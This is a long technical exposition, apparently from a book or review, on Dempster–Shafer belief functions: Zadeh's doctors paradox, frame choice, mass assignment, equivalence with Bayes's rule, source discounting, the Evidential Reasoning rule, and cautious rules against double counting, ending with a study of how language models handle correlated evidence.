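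Tchamova and Dezert present the general version. The first source assigns mass a to A and 1 − a to {A, B}. The second assigns b₁ to {A, B}, b₂ to the whole frame and the remaining 1 − b₁ − b₂ to C. The conflict is K = 1 − b₁ − b₂, so the masses that survive are the first source's masses multiplied by b₁ + b₂, and normalization divides that factor out. The result therefore always equals the first source's masses. The second source has no effect on the result, even though both are supposed to be equally reliable and informative.

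They anticipate the obvious defence, which is that the first source rules out C and so reduces the frame to {A, B}. The second source's masses on {A, B} and on the original frame then both fall on {A, B}, the whole reduced frame. The second source gives no information about the reduced frame, so combining it with the first predictably changes nothing.

Tchamova and Dezert call this defence fallacious. They argue that it treats C as absolutely impossible, when the first source ruled C out from only partial knowledge, and that the second source's evidence should be able to make C possible again. They also see an asymmetry, because the second source has to adapt to the first.

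Xu and colleagues reply that the result is rational if both sources are fully reliable, as Dempster's rule and Bayes's rule both assume. The first source excludes C. The second does not specify how to divide the remaining support between A and B, so the first in effect determines the division. The combined result is therefore consistent with both sources.

This reply succeeds on its own terms. In probability theory, an answer that has probability zero given one piece of evidence also has probability zero given that evidence and anything else compatible with it. This holds even when knowledge is partial, so the objection would count against Bayes's rule as much as against Dempster's. Equally reliable sources also need not have equal influence. A guest who saw which of two brothers broke a vase has more to contribute than an equally honest guest who knows only that one of them did. Dempster's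 rule treats the sources symmetrically, and swapping their order gives the same answer, so the asymmetry in their influence comes from what they report.

Tchamova and Dezert also claim, as a theorem, that Dempster–Shafer theory rests on a contradiction. They argue that a source can rule out an answer with absolute certainty, but that when two sources completely rule out each other's answers, K = 1 and the rule has no result. They conclude that, under the theory, each source has its own access to an absolute truth, yet there cannot be more than one such truth.

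Their conclusion does not follow. If one completely reliable source says the answer is C and another says it is not, the assumptions contradict each other and at least one is false. An undefined result is an appropriate response to such inputs. Conditional probability is also undefined when the conditioning event has probability zero, and few people regard that as a contradiction in the foundations of probability theory.

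The example does show that a user watching for severe conflict can miss a problem. In the mild case K is only 0.1, even though the first mechanic's exclusion of the wiring has made the second one's evidence about it irrelevant. That evidence counts again if the first mechanic gives the wiring even a little support. If the first mechanic puts 0.6 on the motor, 0.39 on {motor, seal} and 0.01 on the wiring, then combining this with the sharply disagreeing second mechanic's evidence raises the wiring to about 0.088 and lowers the motor to 0.553. Xu and colleagues accept that assuming full reliability is a limitation of both rules, and recommend weakening the evidence from less reliable sources before combining it.

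## Listing the possibilities and turning results into masses

Much of the dispute over Zadeh's doctors was about their inputs, such as whether the patient could have two diseases at once and whether a zero meant "impossible" or "not worth mentioning". An analyst has to answer such questions before combining any evidence, by choosing a frame and then turning each piece of evidence into masses.

### Choosing the frame

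The answers on a frame must exclude one another. If a pump's motor and seal can both fail, the frame {motor, seal, wiring} does not work, because evidence of a bad motor would count against a bad seal. Putting mass on the set {motor, seal} does not help, because that means exactly one of them has failed. The analyst has to list the combinations as separate answers: motor alone, seal alone, motor and seal, and so on. If at least one of the three parts has failed, there are seven combinations.

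The list must also contain the truth. This is sometimes easy to ensure, as with a temperature in kelvins, which cannot be below zero (Denœux, 2021, *Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions*). But a risk analyst listing scenarios can hardly be sure of having thought of everything, and Denœux notes that many industrial disasters happen because nobody foresaw some scenario. *Sherlock Holmes Doesn’t Play Dice* (2023) describes the frame as the possibilities a decision-maker has in mind at a given time, which suggests that it may have to grow.

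Adding an answer called "other", the usual precaution, achieves little unless the analyst also reconsiders the masses. Suppose one mechanic puts 0.9 on the motor and 0.1 on the whole frame, while another puts 0.9 on the wiring and 0.1 on the whole frame. Dempster's rule gives the motor and the wiring 0.474 each and leaves 0.053 on the whole frame. If the analyst adds "other" to the frame and changes nothing else, "other" has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of only 0.053.

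Pichon describes a more cautious way to enlarge a frame, which adds the new answer to every set that already has mass. The mechanics' masses of 0.9 then move to {motor, other} and {wiring, other}. These sets overlap only in "other", which gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the conflict disappears. The way the frame is enlarged therefore determines whether combining the same two opinions nearly rules out an unlisted fault or strongly supports one.

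The right choice depends on what the mechanics saw. A burnt-out winding is evidence against a blocked inlet as much as against bad wiring, so the mass from that finding should stay on the motor. But a mechanic who only picked the most likely of three faults has no evidence against a fourth. The analyst therefore has to consider each source separately. This is difficult when the fourth possibility is "other", because nobody can say how often an unspecified fault produces a grinding noise.

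### Sources with different lists

Sources may also use different frames. In *FNBT*, He, Ma and colleagues (2025) imagine two programs that classify iris flowers. The first was trained only on Setosa and Versicolor, and the second only on Versicolor and Virginica. Suppose the first assigns a mass of 0.9 to Setosa and 0.1 to Versicolor, and the second assigns 0.9 to Virginica and 0.1 to Versicolor. Under Dempster's rule, the flower is then certain to be a Versicolor, which reproduces Zadeh's example.

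He and colleagues remedy this by including all three species in the frame and treating each mass as a rejection of the other species that the program knows. Mass on Setosa becomes mass on {Setosa, Virginica}, because the program has only rejected Versicolor. With the numbers above, the combined masses are 0.81 on {Setosa, Virginica}, 0.09 on Setosa, 0.09 on Virginica and 0.01 on Versicolor, with no conflict.

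This is more sensible than certainty about Versicolor, but it relies on a doubtful assumption. Virginica flowers look much more like Versicolor than like Setosa, so a program never trained on Virginica would probably label it Versicolor. A strong vote for Setosa is therefore evidence against Virginica too, but the new masses don't reflect this. The method also uses only the masses to determine when to enlarge the frame, so it cannot distinguish a doctor who has ruled out concussion from one who never considered it.

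Smets proposed the open-world alternative, which leaves the frame unchanged and keeps conflicting products on the empty set. But according to He and colleagues, this gives the user no idea which answer is missing.

### Finer and coarser lists

The analyst also has to decide how finely to divide the possible answers. In one of Pichon's examples, an enemy will attack one of five targets (two cities and three military bases). One spy's message puts a mass of 0.9 on {base 1, city 2}, and another's puts 0.8 on {base 1, city 1}. Both put the rest on the whole frame. Only base 1 is in both sets, so it receives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 when the messages are combined.

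Now suppose the commander only wants to know whether the target is a base or a city, and the analyst uses a frame with just those two answers. Each message covers both answers, so neither carries any information. The belief that the target is a base falls from 0.72 to 0. Conflict can vanish in the same way. If the second message lists {base 2, city 1} instead, K is 0.72 on the frame of five targets and 0 on the frame of two.

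It is therefore better to combine the evidence on a frame fine enough for every source and group the answers afterwards. A source with a coarser list causes no difficulty. Denœux mentions cameras and sensors that watch a road, some of which detect only whether an object is a pedestrian while others distinguish kinds of vehicle. The mass that a pedestrian detector puts on "not a pedestrian" moves to the set of all the vehicles and other objects on the finer list. The drawback of a fine frame is that each extra answer doubles the number of sets. Five answers give 31 non-empty sets, and twenty give more than a million.

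### Asking for degrees of support

The simplest way to obtain masses is to ask someone how strongly the evidence supports each set. The mechanic who heard grinding assigned 0.6 to {motor, seal} this way. The question needs careful wording because people use the same numbers for support and probability. Pearl (1990) observes in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* that someone who thinks a claim is true but is "only 20% sure" still expects the listener to become more confident of it. A mass of 0.2 on the claim and 0.8 on the whole frame captures this well.

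A person who answers "50 per cent" may mean "I have no idea". If the analyst records two such answers as support of 0.5 each for the same hypothesis, Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.75, even though neither person knew anything about it.

*INFOGATHERER* (2026) uses a language model to read medical or legal documents and assign masses to possible answers. The model can assign mass only to single answers, pairs of answers or the whole frame, and it must put mass on the whole frame when a passage is vague or contradicts itself. These limits keep the calculation manageable but lose information. If a passage narrows five diagnoses to three, the mass has to go on all five, as if the passage had ruled none out. The researchers checked the program's network of variables against a known one and found that, on average, 91 per cent of the links it proposed were correct. This is encouraging about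 the links, but it does not test whether the masses are accurate.

### Measured reliability

Records of a source's past performance can replace judgement. Pichon considers a message from an ally that the target is base 1 or city 1, sent over a link with a 0.1 probability of being out of order. The 0.9 probability that the link works becomes mass on {base 1, city 1}, and the remaining 0.1 goes on the whole frame, as with Betty's testimony about the fallen limb.

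This calculation needs the probability that the source is working. Records more often show how often it was right, which is different because a useless source can be right by luck. For example, someone who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin is right half the time, but their answers should get a mass of 0, not 0.5.

### Sensitivity and specificity

For a test with known error rates, the masses can come from likelihoods, which are the probabilities of the observed result under each answer. Xu and colleagues use a rapid Covid-19 test that is positive for 90 per cent of infected people (a sensitivity of 0.9) and negative for 80 per cent of uninfected people (a specificity of 0.8). A positive result therefore has a likelihood of 0.9 if the person is infected and 0.2 if not.

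Denœux presents a method that goes back to Shafer. It divides every likelihood by the largest one, treats the results as the plausibilities of the single answers, and lists the answers from most to least plausible. Each drop in plausibility becomes mass on the set of answers above the drop, and the lowest plausibility becomes mass on the whole frame. For the positive test, the plausibilities are 1 for "infected" and 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.222 for "not infected", so "infected" gets a mass of 1 − 0.222 = 0.778 and the whole frame gets 0.222.

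The same method applies to the coin. A source that is right 60 per cent of the time, whichever answer is true, gives likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.4 and plausibilities of 1 and 0.667. Its report should be given a mass of 0.333, not 0.6, and a source that is right 50 per cent of the time should be given a mass of 0.

It also shows when mass belongs on a larger set. Suppose that a pump gives a low pressure reading with probability 0.9 if the motor is at fault, 0.9 if the seal is and 0.2 if the wiring is. A low reading cannot distinguish the motor from the seal, so both have plausibility 1, and 0.778 goes on {motor, seal}. If a bad seal gave a low reading only 60 per cent of the time, the reading would favour the motor slightly:

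| Set | Seal likelihood 0.9 | Seal likelihood 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| motor | 0 | 0.333 |
| motor or seal | 0.778 | 0.444 |
| whole frame | 0.222 | 0.222 |

### Zeros and general rules

An answer gets a plausibility of zero only if the result could never occur when that answer is true. Under Dempster's rule, no later evidence can restore an answer that one source has excluded in this way, as He and colleagues prove.

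An analyst can set a likelihood to zero if logic or physics rules the finding out, but not just because it is missing from a short record. If a laboratory has tested 50 patients with concussion and never seen a certain finding, the true rate could easily be 5 per cent. With Zadeh's numbers, even a rate of one in a thousand would be enough to change the diagnosis. An analyst who has only the 50 patients should enter a small positive likelihood and try several values to see whether the conclusion depends on it.

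Masses are also better suited to particular results than to general rules. Pearl considers the rules "if A then B, with certainty 0.9" and "if not A then B, with certainty 0.7". B should get at least 0.7 whether or not A is true. A common way of turning such rules into masses puts 0.9 on "not A, or B" and 0.7 on "A, or B". Dempster's rule then gives B a belief of only 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. *The validity of Dempster-Shafer belief functions*, a reply to Pearl and Shafer, accepts Pearl's argument under its stated assumptions but questions whether a representation must have a meaning independent of the reasoning process that uses it. Even so, it is safer to wait for a test's result and convert the likelihoods of that result into masses than to enter the test's error rates as general rules.

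### The equivalence with Bayes's rule

An analyst may also have a prior, which is a starting probability for each answer. The equivalence theorem of Xu and colleagues then applies, provided that all the masses are on single answers and the results are independent of one another given the true answer. The analyst must include the prior only once and enter each result as a normalized likelihood, meaning the result's likelihood under each answer divided by the sum of those likelihoods.

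The proof is short. With masses on single answers, two masses overlap only when they are on the same answer, so Dempster's rule multiplies the numbers for each answer and rescales. Bayes's rule does the same with the prior and the raw likelihoods:

p(Hᵢ | E₁, …, E_L) ∝ p(Hᵢ) × p(E₁ | Hᵢ) × … × p(E_L | Hᵢ)

Normalizing a result's likelihoods divides them all by the same number, which cancels when the final probabilities are rescaled to 1.

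In the Covid-19 example, 10 per cent of people in the area are infected. Dividing the likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.2 by their sum, 1.1, gives 0.818 and 0.182.

| Answer | Prior | Normalized likelihood | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infected | 0.1 | 0.818 | 0.0818 | 0.333 |
| not infected | 0.9 | 0.182 | 0.1636 | 0.667 |

A count of people gives the same answer. Of 1,000 people, 100 are infected and 90 of them test positive, while 180 of the 900 uninfected people also test positive. Only 90 of the 270 positive results, or one third, come from infected people. The conflict between the prior and the test is 0.755 even though neither is faulty, because a positive result for an uncommon disease always conflicts strongly with the prior.

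### Counting the prior twice

The condition that the prior enters only once is easy to violate. Suppose two clinics test the same person independently and both tests are positive. The correct calculation compares 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 with 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036, which gives a probability of infection of 0.692.

But each clinic may have already included the prior and reported its posterior, the revised probability of 0.333. If the analyst combines these two reports by Dempster's rule, the products are 0.111 for infection and 0.444 for no infection, so the combined probability of infection is 0.2. The second positive test appears to make infection less likely because the analyst has counted the low prior twice.

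Xu and colleagues find the same mistake in an example that Dezert, Tchamova and two others published in 2013 to argue that the two rules agree only when the prior is uniform. A hypothesis has a prior of 0.2, and three independent events would separately change this to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6. Combining these three posteriors directly gives 0.143. Dividing the prior out of each one and then including it once gives 0.727. The second event is strong evidence for the hypothesis because it raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, but combining the posteriors directly treats it as neutral. With a uniform prior, each posterior equals the normalized likelihood, so the mistake doesn't change the result. This explains why Dezert and colleagues concluded that the rules agree only in that case.

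The error is a danger with classifiers because their output probabilities usually reflect how common each answer was in the training data. An analyst who combines several classifiers needs to know those frequencies and divide them out.

### Pearl's challenge

The equivalence raises an awkward question for the theory. Pearl shows that a prior makes most of a mass function's structure irrelevant, even when its masses are on larger sets. A prior puts its mass on single answers. When Dempster's rule multiplies the prior for an answer w by the mass on a set A, the product survives only if A contains w. The total for w is therefore its prior multiplied by all the mass on sets that contain w, which is the plausibility of w:

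combined mass on w ∝ prior(w) × Pl({w})

The plausibilities of the single answers act exactly as likelihoods, as the positive Covid-19 test illustrates. There are several ways to turn this result into masses. Besides normalized likelihoods and Denœux's method, there is Smets's generalized Bayes theorem, which treats a result as evidence against each answer that rarely produces it. An infected person does not test positive with probability 0.1, so 0.1 goes on "not infected". An uninfected person does not test positive with probability 0.8, so 0.8 goes on "infected". In each case, the remaining mass goes on the whole frame. Dempster's rule then combines the two mass functions.

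| Method | Infected | Not infected | Whole frame | Infected, after combining with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| normalized likelihoods | 0.818 | 0.182 | 0 | 0.333 |
| likelihoods divided by the largest | 0.778 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.333 |
| generalized Bayes theorem | 0.783 | 0.022 | 0.196 | 0.333 |

The mass functions differ, but in each of them "infected" is 4.5 times as plausible as "not infected", so the prior of 0.1 always leads to 0.333. To combine several results, the analyst can multiply their plausibilities for each answer without using Dempster's rule. This requires one number per answer instead of one per set, and Pearl asks why anyone would need the more complicated method.

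He suggests that belief functions could help translate what people say into likelihoods. Saying that the evidence supports B to degree p would mean that the evidence is 1 / (1 − p) times as likely if B is true as if B is false, so support of 0.8 becomes a likelihood ratio of 5. This role is useful but modest, and Pearl's argument seems decisive as long as everyone accepts a full prior.

### When no prior is agreed

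Bayes's rule gives no posterior without a prior, but belief functions still give a result. Denœux points out that the generalized Bayes theorem needs no prior and agrees with Bayes's rule when someone supplies one. A laboratory can therefore report its masses and let each reader add a prior, although reporting the likelihoods would serve the same purpose.

Readers may mistake belief for probability. Under Denœux's method, the positive test gives a belief in infection of 0.778, but if one person in ten is infected, the probability of infection given that result is 0.333. The belief measures only the support from this test, so it is not a lower bound on the probability that the person is infected.

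Xu and colleagues show that treating belief and plausibility as bounds can fail even without a prior. One source assigns 0.8 to a hypothesis and 0.1 to its only rival, leaving 0.1 uncommitted. A second source assigns them 0.6 and 0.2, leaving 0.2 uncommitted. The combined belief in the hypothesis is 0.897 and its plausibility is 0.923. But if each source's uncommitted mass goes to the hypothesis before the combination, the result is 0.973, which is above the upper bound.

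Masses on sets are more useful when people agree on part of a prior. Suppose a workshop's records show that 70 per cent of pump failures are mechanical and 30 per cent electrical, but do not distinguish motor faults from seal faults. The prior puts 0.7 on {motor, seal} and 0.3 on the wiring. A new reading is twice as likely with either mechanical fault as with an electrical one. Denœux's method turns this reading into masses of 0.5 on {motor, seal} and 0.5 on the whole frame. Dempster's rule combines these with the prior and gives the wiring 0.15 / 0.85 = 0.176. Bayes's rule gives the same value, however mechanical faults divide between motors and seals.

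Normalized likelihoods would put 0.4 on the motor, 0.4 on the seal and 0.2 on the wiring, which would give a result of 0.097 for the wiring. That result is wrong because the theorem that justifies normalized likelihoods assumes a prior on single answers. So the structure that Pearl found redundant matters here, and the analyst has to put the mass on the set to get the right answer.

A Bayesian could also get 0.176 by treating "mechanical" as a single answer, but only until another test separates the motor from the seal. The result then depends on how the probability is divided between the two, which nobody has agreed on. Dempster's rule will still give a belief and a plausibility, but these can be more precise than the available knowledge justifies. Pearl illustrates this with the three prisoners problem. If nobody knows how the guard chooses whom to name when Art is to die, Art's probability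 of dying could be anything from 0 to one half, yet the belief and the plausibility are both one half.

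## Checking whether the sources are reliable and distinct

Before combining two mass functions, an analyst has to check whether either source may have failed in a way its masses don't account for, and whether the two sources share any evidence. An unnoticed failure can create a conflict that leads Dempster's rule to an absurd answer, as in Zadeh's example of the two doctors. Shared evidence tends to make the sources' agreement look stronger than it is.

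### Discounting a source

Shafer's 1976 book deals with a doubtful source by moving a share α of its mass to the whole frame. This step, called discounting, replaces the masses m with new masses m′:

m′(A) = (1 − α) · m(A), for every set A other than Θ

m′(Θ) = (1 − α) · m(Θ) + α

Here α is the probability that the source is unreliable, in which case its report carries no information. With α = 0 the masses don't change, and with α = 1 only total ignorance remains. Some authors, including Xu and colleagues, instead use α for the share of its original mass that the source keeps.

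Suppose an analyst discounts both of Zadeh's doctors by 0.1. The first doctor's masses become 0.891 for meningitis, 0.009 for tumour and 0.1 for Θ. The second doctor's are the same, with concussion in place of meningitis. Four totals survive:

- meningitis: 0.891 × 0.1 = 0.0891
- concussion: 0.1 × 0.891 = 0.0891
- tumour: 0.009 × 0.009 + 2 × 0.009 × 0.1 = 0.001881
- whole frame: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

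Dividing by their sum, 0.190081, gives the row for 0.1 in this table:

| α for both doctors | Meningitis and concussion, each | Tumour | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.330 | 0.340 | 0.00003 |
| 0.001 | 0.471 | 0.057 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 0.490 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.469 | 0.010 | 0.053 |
| 0.5 | 0.330 | 0.007 | 0.333 |

Discounting each doctor's evidence by one per cent lowers the belief in a tumour from 1 to about 0.015, because each doctor now assigns some mass to a set that contains the other's diagnosis. This belief changes little as the discount rate α rises from 0.01 to 0.5, so an analyst who knows α only roughly can still dismiss the tumour.

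The choice between meningitis and concussion is much more sensitive to the discounts, which largely determine which source prevails when the conflict is this sharp. If α is 0.05 for the first doctor and 0.2 for the second, meningitis gets 0.784 and concussion 0.165. Swapping the discounts reverses these results.

### Where the discount comes from

The best basis for α is a record of how often the source fails. This is more often than it is wrong, because a failing source can still be right by chance. Suppose a source answers yes-or-no questions, is always right when it works and guesses at random when it fails. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, it must fail 20 per cent of the time, since half its guesses are right, so α is 0.2.

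Masses based on measured error rates already account for the recorded failures, so discounting them for those failures would count the same doubt twice. A further discount makes sense only for failures missing from the records, such as the chance that a laboratory mixed up two patients' samples.

Without records, people are tempted to look at the conflict first and then choose an α that makes the result look reasonable. This fits the answer to the analyst's expectations. With Zadeh's doctors, someone who already favours meningitis can get 0.784 for it by deciding that the second doctor is less reliable.

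A second objection is that an analyst who raises α because the doctors disagree, and then combines their opinions, uses the disagreement twice. Normalization already lowers the sources' reliabilities when they disagree, as it did with the two contradictory witnesses. In the calculation with α = 0.1, it lowers each doctor's reliability from 0.9 to 0.474. Being unsure about α is no reason to raise it either. If 0.05 and 0.15 seem equally likely for each doctor, and the two doctors' reliabilities are independent, the result is the same as for 0.1.

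Pichon, Destercke and Burger propose a systematic way to select assumptions about the sources when little is known about their behaviour. Their method compares possible assumptions by how specific and consistent the resulting conclusions are. A fixed procedure leaves analysts less room to adjust the assumptions toward a result they want than choosing α case by case. But it can't establish how the sources actually behave, because two sources can give specific and consistent reports and both be wrong. It is safer to set α before seeing the reports, or at least to publish the results for a range of values.

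### What a source does when it fails

Discounting assumes that nothing is known about how an unreliable source produces its report, but the analyst often knows more. *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) describes 21 models of partly reliable sources and calculates the masses for each. It assumes that there are only two answers, A and not A, that all the sources follow the same model, and that the sources are independent given the true answer.

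Each report has three parameters. The first, x, is the mass on A plus the mass on the whole frame. The second, y, is the mass on "not A" plus the mass on the whole frame, and z is the mass on the whole frame alone. If X, Y and Z are the products of these parameters over all the reports, then:

Bel(A) = (X − Z) / (X + Y − Z)

Pl(A) = X / (X + Y − Z)

For example, if each source tells the truth with probability 0.8 and otherwise behaves in some unknown way, a report of A has x = 1, y = 0.2 and z = 0.2, and a report of "not A" has x = 0.2, y = 1 and z = 0.2. Combining one report of each kind gives X = 0.2, Y = 0.2 and Z = 0.04, so the belief in A is 0.16 / 0.36 ≈ 0.444.

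The next table compares this model with three others. In each, the source tells the truth with probability 0.8, and the models differ only in what it does the rest of the time. Each entry is an interval from belief to plausibility.

| Behaviour when the source fails | One report of A | Two reports of A | One report of A, one of "not A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| unknown | 0.8 to 1 | 0.96 to 1 | 0.444 to 0.556 |
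| tosses a fair coin | 0.889 to 1 | 0.988 to 1 | 0.471 to 0.529 |
| always reports A | 0.8 to 1 | 0.96 to 1 | 0 |
| reports the opposite of the truth | 0.8 | 0.941 | 0.5 |

The first row is ordinary discounting with α = 0.2. After one report, it gives the same belief as a model in which a failed source always says A, so discounting is a cautious choice when nobody knows how the source fails. But the two models give different results when reports conflict. If a failed source always says A, only a working source can say "not A", so a single such report establishes that A is false.

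The last row covers a source that lies, which discounting can't represent. Discounting can reduce the weight of a report of A to very little, but it can't make the report count against A, as a report from someone who lies 80 per cent of the time does. For N liars who all agree, the model gives rᴺ / (rᴺ + (1 − r)ᴺ), where r is the probability of telling the truth. Haenni and Hartmann trace this formula to Laplace.

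Some sources err in only one direction. A prime always passes the Miller–Rabin test, a common computer test for prime numbers, while a number that is not prime passes any one round with probability at most one quarter. A single failed round therefore proves that the number is not prime, and five passes give a belief of at least 1 − (1/4)⁵, or about 0.999, that it is prime.

The models also apply when only one of a source's two error rates is known. Suppose a medical test detects 90 per cent of infections, but nobody has measured how often it is positive in healthy people. A negative result then gives a belief of 0.9 that the person is not infected. A positive result gives a belief of 0 that the person is infected, however good the test is at detecting infections, because healthy people might all test positive too.

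### The Evidential Reasoning rule

Xu and colleagues object to discounting for another reason. They think Shafer's method is not a proper probabilistic calculation, because it adds doubt about the source to the mass that the source put on the whole frame, Θ. After discounting, a doctor who says "it could be any of the three" and a doctor who may be incompetent both have mass on Θ, even though the cases are different.

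The Evidential Reasoning rule, which Yang and Xu introduced in 2013, multiplies all of a source's masses by a weight, including the mass on Θ, and stores the remainder separately, outside the frame. When the rule combines two sources, it multiplies each source's remainder by each of the other's masses and assigns the product to the same set as that mass. At the end, it drops the product of the two remainders and rescales the rest to sum to 1. The rule also distinguishes a source's weight (its importance) from its reliability (its ability to lead to a correct conclusion), although the two numbers may be equal. If both are 1, the rule gives the same result as Dempster's rule.

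If each of Zadeh's doctors has a weight and a reliability of 0.9, the rule gives 0.495 each to meningitis and concussion and 0.010 to the tumour. Discounting gave 0.469 each to meningitis and concussion and 0.010 to the tumour, and left 0.053 uncommitted. The proportions among the three diagnoses are the same under both methods, which differ only in the share left uncommitted.

That share matters more when the sources are weak. Suppose two sources both support A, and each has a weight and a reliability of only 0.1. Discounting gives A a belief of 0.19 and leaves 0.81 uncommitted. The Evidential Reasoning rule gives A the full 1, because no other answer has any support and the remainder has been dropped. So reliability in this rule controls how much a source counts relative to the others, and indicates little about how far to trust the final result. Xu and colleagues call the difference between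 the methods "subtle but vital". Shafer's version has an advantage for someone who must decide whether the evidence is good enough to act on, because its result shows the doubt.

### Counting one report twice

None of these methods protects against counting the same witness more than once. If a report supports A to degree 0.6 and the analyst enters it twice, Dempster's rule raises the belief in A to 0.84. Three copies raise it to 0.936, and ten raise it to 0.9999.

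Counting a report twice can also tip the balance between conflicting sources. If one report supports A to degree 0.6 and another supports "not A" to the same degree, Dempster's rule assigns 0.375 to each and leaves 0.25 uncommitted. Entering the first report twice raises A to 0.677 and lowers "not A" to 0.194, although the copy adds no new evidence.

Exact copies are fairly easy to catch, but partial overlap is harder. Dempster observed in 1967 that the opinions of people with overlapping experiences are not independent sources, whereas separate random samples from a population clearly are. Two doctors who trained at the same hospital fall somewhere between these cases, but it is hard to say where.

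### Independence as a judgement

Shafer replied to Seidenfeld that Bayesians also have to judge independence before they calculate, an argument that goes back to Thomas Bayes's essay on probability. Suppose a person has assigned probabilities P(B) and P(A and B), and then learns that B has happened. Bayes changes the probability of A to P(A and B) / P(B). Textbooks call this ratio the conditional probability of A given B, which makes the step look like a definition.

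According to Shafer, Bayesian conditioning on B requires a judgement about how the person learned B. The way they learned it must have nothing to do with the uncertainties in a bet on A that is called off if B does not happen. The guard's answer in the three prisoners puzzle violates this condition.

A Bayesian has the extra option of modelling how two sources depend on each other and checking the model against records. If two doctors are each wrong in 10 per cent of cases and their errors are independent, both should be wrong in about 1 per cent. If records showed both wrong in 6 per cent, the doctors would not be distinct sources. Without such records, the Bayesian also has to guess whether the sources are distinct.

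Shafer's own remedy, as with the burglar and the dog, is to regroup the evidence into items whose uncertainties are separate. The main American conference on artificial intelligence rejected the paper he submitted on this in 1984, and it remained a working paper until 2016. Suppose two doctors have looked at the same scan, which supports a diagnosis to degree 0.6. Each has also done a separate examination that supports it to degree 0.5, so each reports 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Combining the two reports gives 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96, but this counts the scan twice. Combining the scan and the two examinations as three items gives 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.9.

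### The cautious rule

The analyst can sort the evidence again only if they know what the sources share. For cases where nobody knows, Denœux (2007) proposes the cautious rule in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*. This rule is idempotent, meaning that combining a report with itself returns the same report.

The cautious rule breaks each mass function into simple pieces. Each piece supports one set A to degree 1 − w(A) and leaves the weight w(A) on the whole frame, so a smaller weight means stronger support. For each set, Dempster's rule multiplies the two sources' weights, whereas the cautious rule takes the smaller one. When the report that supports A to degree 0.6 is entered twice, both weights are 0.4, so the cautious rule keeps the weight at 0.4 and the belief in A at 0.6.

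The general formula for the weights uses q(B), the total mass on sets that contain all of B:

w(A) = Π q(B)^((−1)^(|B| − |A| + 1)), over all B that contain A

Here |B| is the number of answers in B. The formula needs some mass on the whole frame, so it applies to the doctors' opinions in Zadeh's example only after discounting.

Denœux derives the rule from the principle of least commitment, under which nobody should believe more than the evidence requires. If one reliable source indicates that the truth lies in A and another indicates that it lies in B, the least committed conclusion is that it lies in their overlap, the largest set contained in both. Denœux applies the same reasoning to the weights. The combined evidence should support every set at least as strongly as each source does, so each combined weight can be no larger than either source's weight. The least committed choice is therefore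 the smaller of the two, and Denœux proves that it always gives a valid mass function.

The cautious rule gives the same result in whatever order the sources come, and if two sources share some evidence, it counts that evidence only once. In the example of the shared scan, it gives 0.8 because it treats the two separate examinations as if they might be the same one. The correct value is 0.9, so the cautious rule's result is 0.1 too low, while Dempster's rule gives a result 0.06 too high.

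Denœux describes another drawback. When a source has a weight greater than 1, the rule can change that source's beliefs even if the other source adds no evidence. Suppose a mechanic puts 0.4 on {motor, seal}, 0.4 on {seal, wiring} and 0.2 on the whole frame. The weight for the seal alone is (0.6 × 0.6) / (1 × 0.2) = 1.8. A second mechanic who knows nothing has a weight of 1 for every set. Taking the smaller weight replaces 1.8 with 1, and the belief in the seal rises from 0 to 0.444. Denœux points out that most mass functions in practice have no weights above 1, including those that come from discounting a plain statement or from the generalized Bayes theorem. An analyst can check for weights above 1 before using the rule.

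The cautious rule also does little about conflict. For Zadeh's doctors with a discount of 0.1, its normalized version gives meningitis and concussion 0.471 each and the tumour 0.005. The main difference from Dempster's rule is that the cautious rule counts the small support for a tumour, which both doctors expressed, only once.

Multiplying the masses is the right way to pair up two sources' sets if the sources are independent, but other pairings are possible. In *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources*, Cattaneo argues that multiplying is hazardous when independence is doubtful, because it can create conflict even between identical reports. If a mechanic gives the motor 0.7 and the wiring 0.3, combining this opinion with a copy of itself produces a conflict of 0.42 and raises the motor to 0.845. Cattaneo suggests choosing the pairing with the least conflict, which here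 matches the copy with the original and returns 0.7 and 0.3. With three or more sources, however, the result can depend on how they are grouped.

Even this rule doesn't resolve the paradox in Zadeh's original example. The least possible conflict between the two doctors is 0.99, and they can agree only on a tumour, so normalization again makes the tumour certain. Suspecting that one doctor is unreliable therefore removes the paradox, but suspecting that they share evidence does not.

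In *Idempotent merging of Belief Functions*, Destercke and Dubois agree that a cautious rule should be idempotent, meaning that it leaves repeated information unchanged, but they find several reasonable ways to build one. They also consider requiring each single answer's combined plausibility to equal the smaller of its two original plausibilities. This is a natural requirement, but for many pairs of mass functions no combination meets it. Idempotence alone therefore doesn't single out one rule, and the choice among the candidates depends partly on convenience.

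### Language models that combine reports

Language models now often combine evidence themselves, such as when answering a question from several documents that may all repeat one source. A common precaution is to tell the model to count each source once. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested how well this works in problems with a known correct answer.

Each problem has a hidden yes-or-no state and two sources. Each source issues three reports, each correct with probability 0.65. The researchers varied the correlation between the errors of one source's reports from 0, where the reports are independent, to 1, where they are copies. They used 744 problems at each of four correlation levels, 2,976 in all. The prompt stated the starting probability, the reliability and the correlation, so the model had the information needed to calculate the exact Bayesian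 answer.

The set-up also lets us calculate the error of simple rules before we test any model. Each error below is the average squared difference between a rule's probability and the exact one.

| Correlation | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of three agreeing reports, in independent reports | 3 | 1.70 | 1.27 | 1 |
| Error from counting all reports as independent | 0 | 0.0092 | 0.0209 | 0.0296 |
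| Error from counting only each source's first report | 0.0447 | 0.0235 | 0.0117 | 0 |
| Error from counting each source's majority as one report | 0.0188 | 0.0052 | 0.0012 | 0 |

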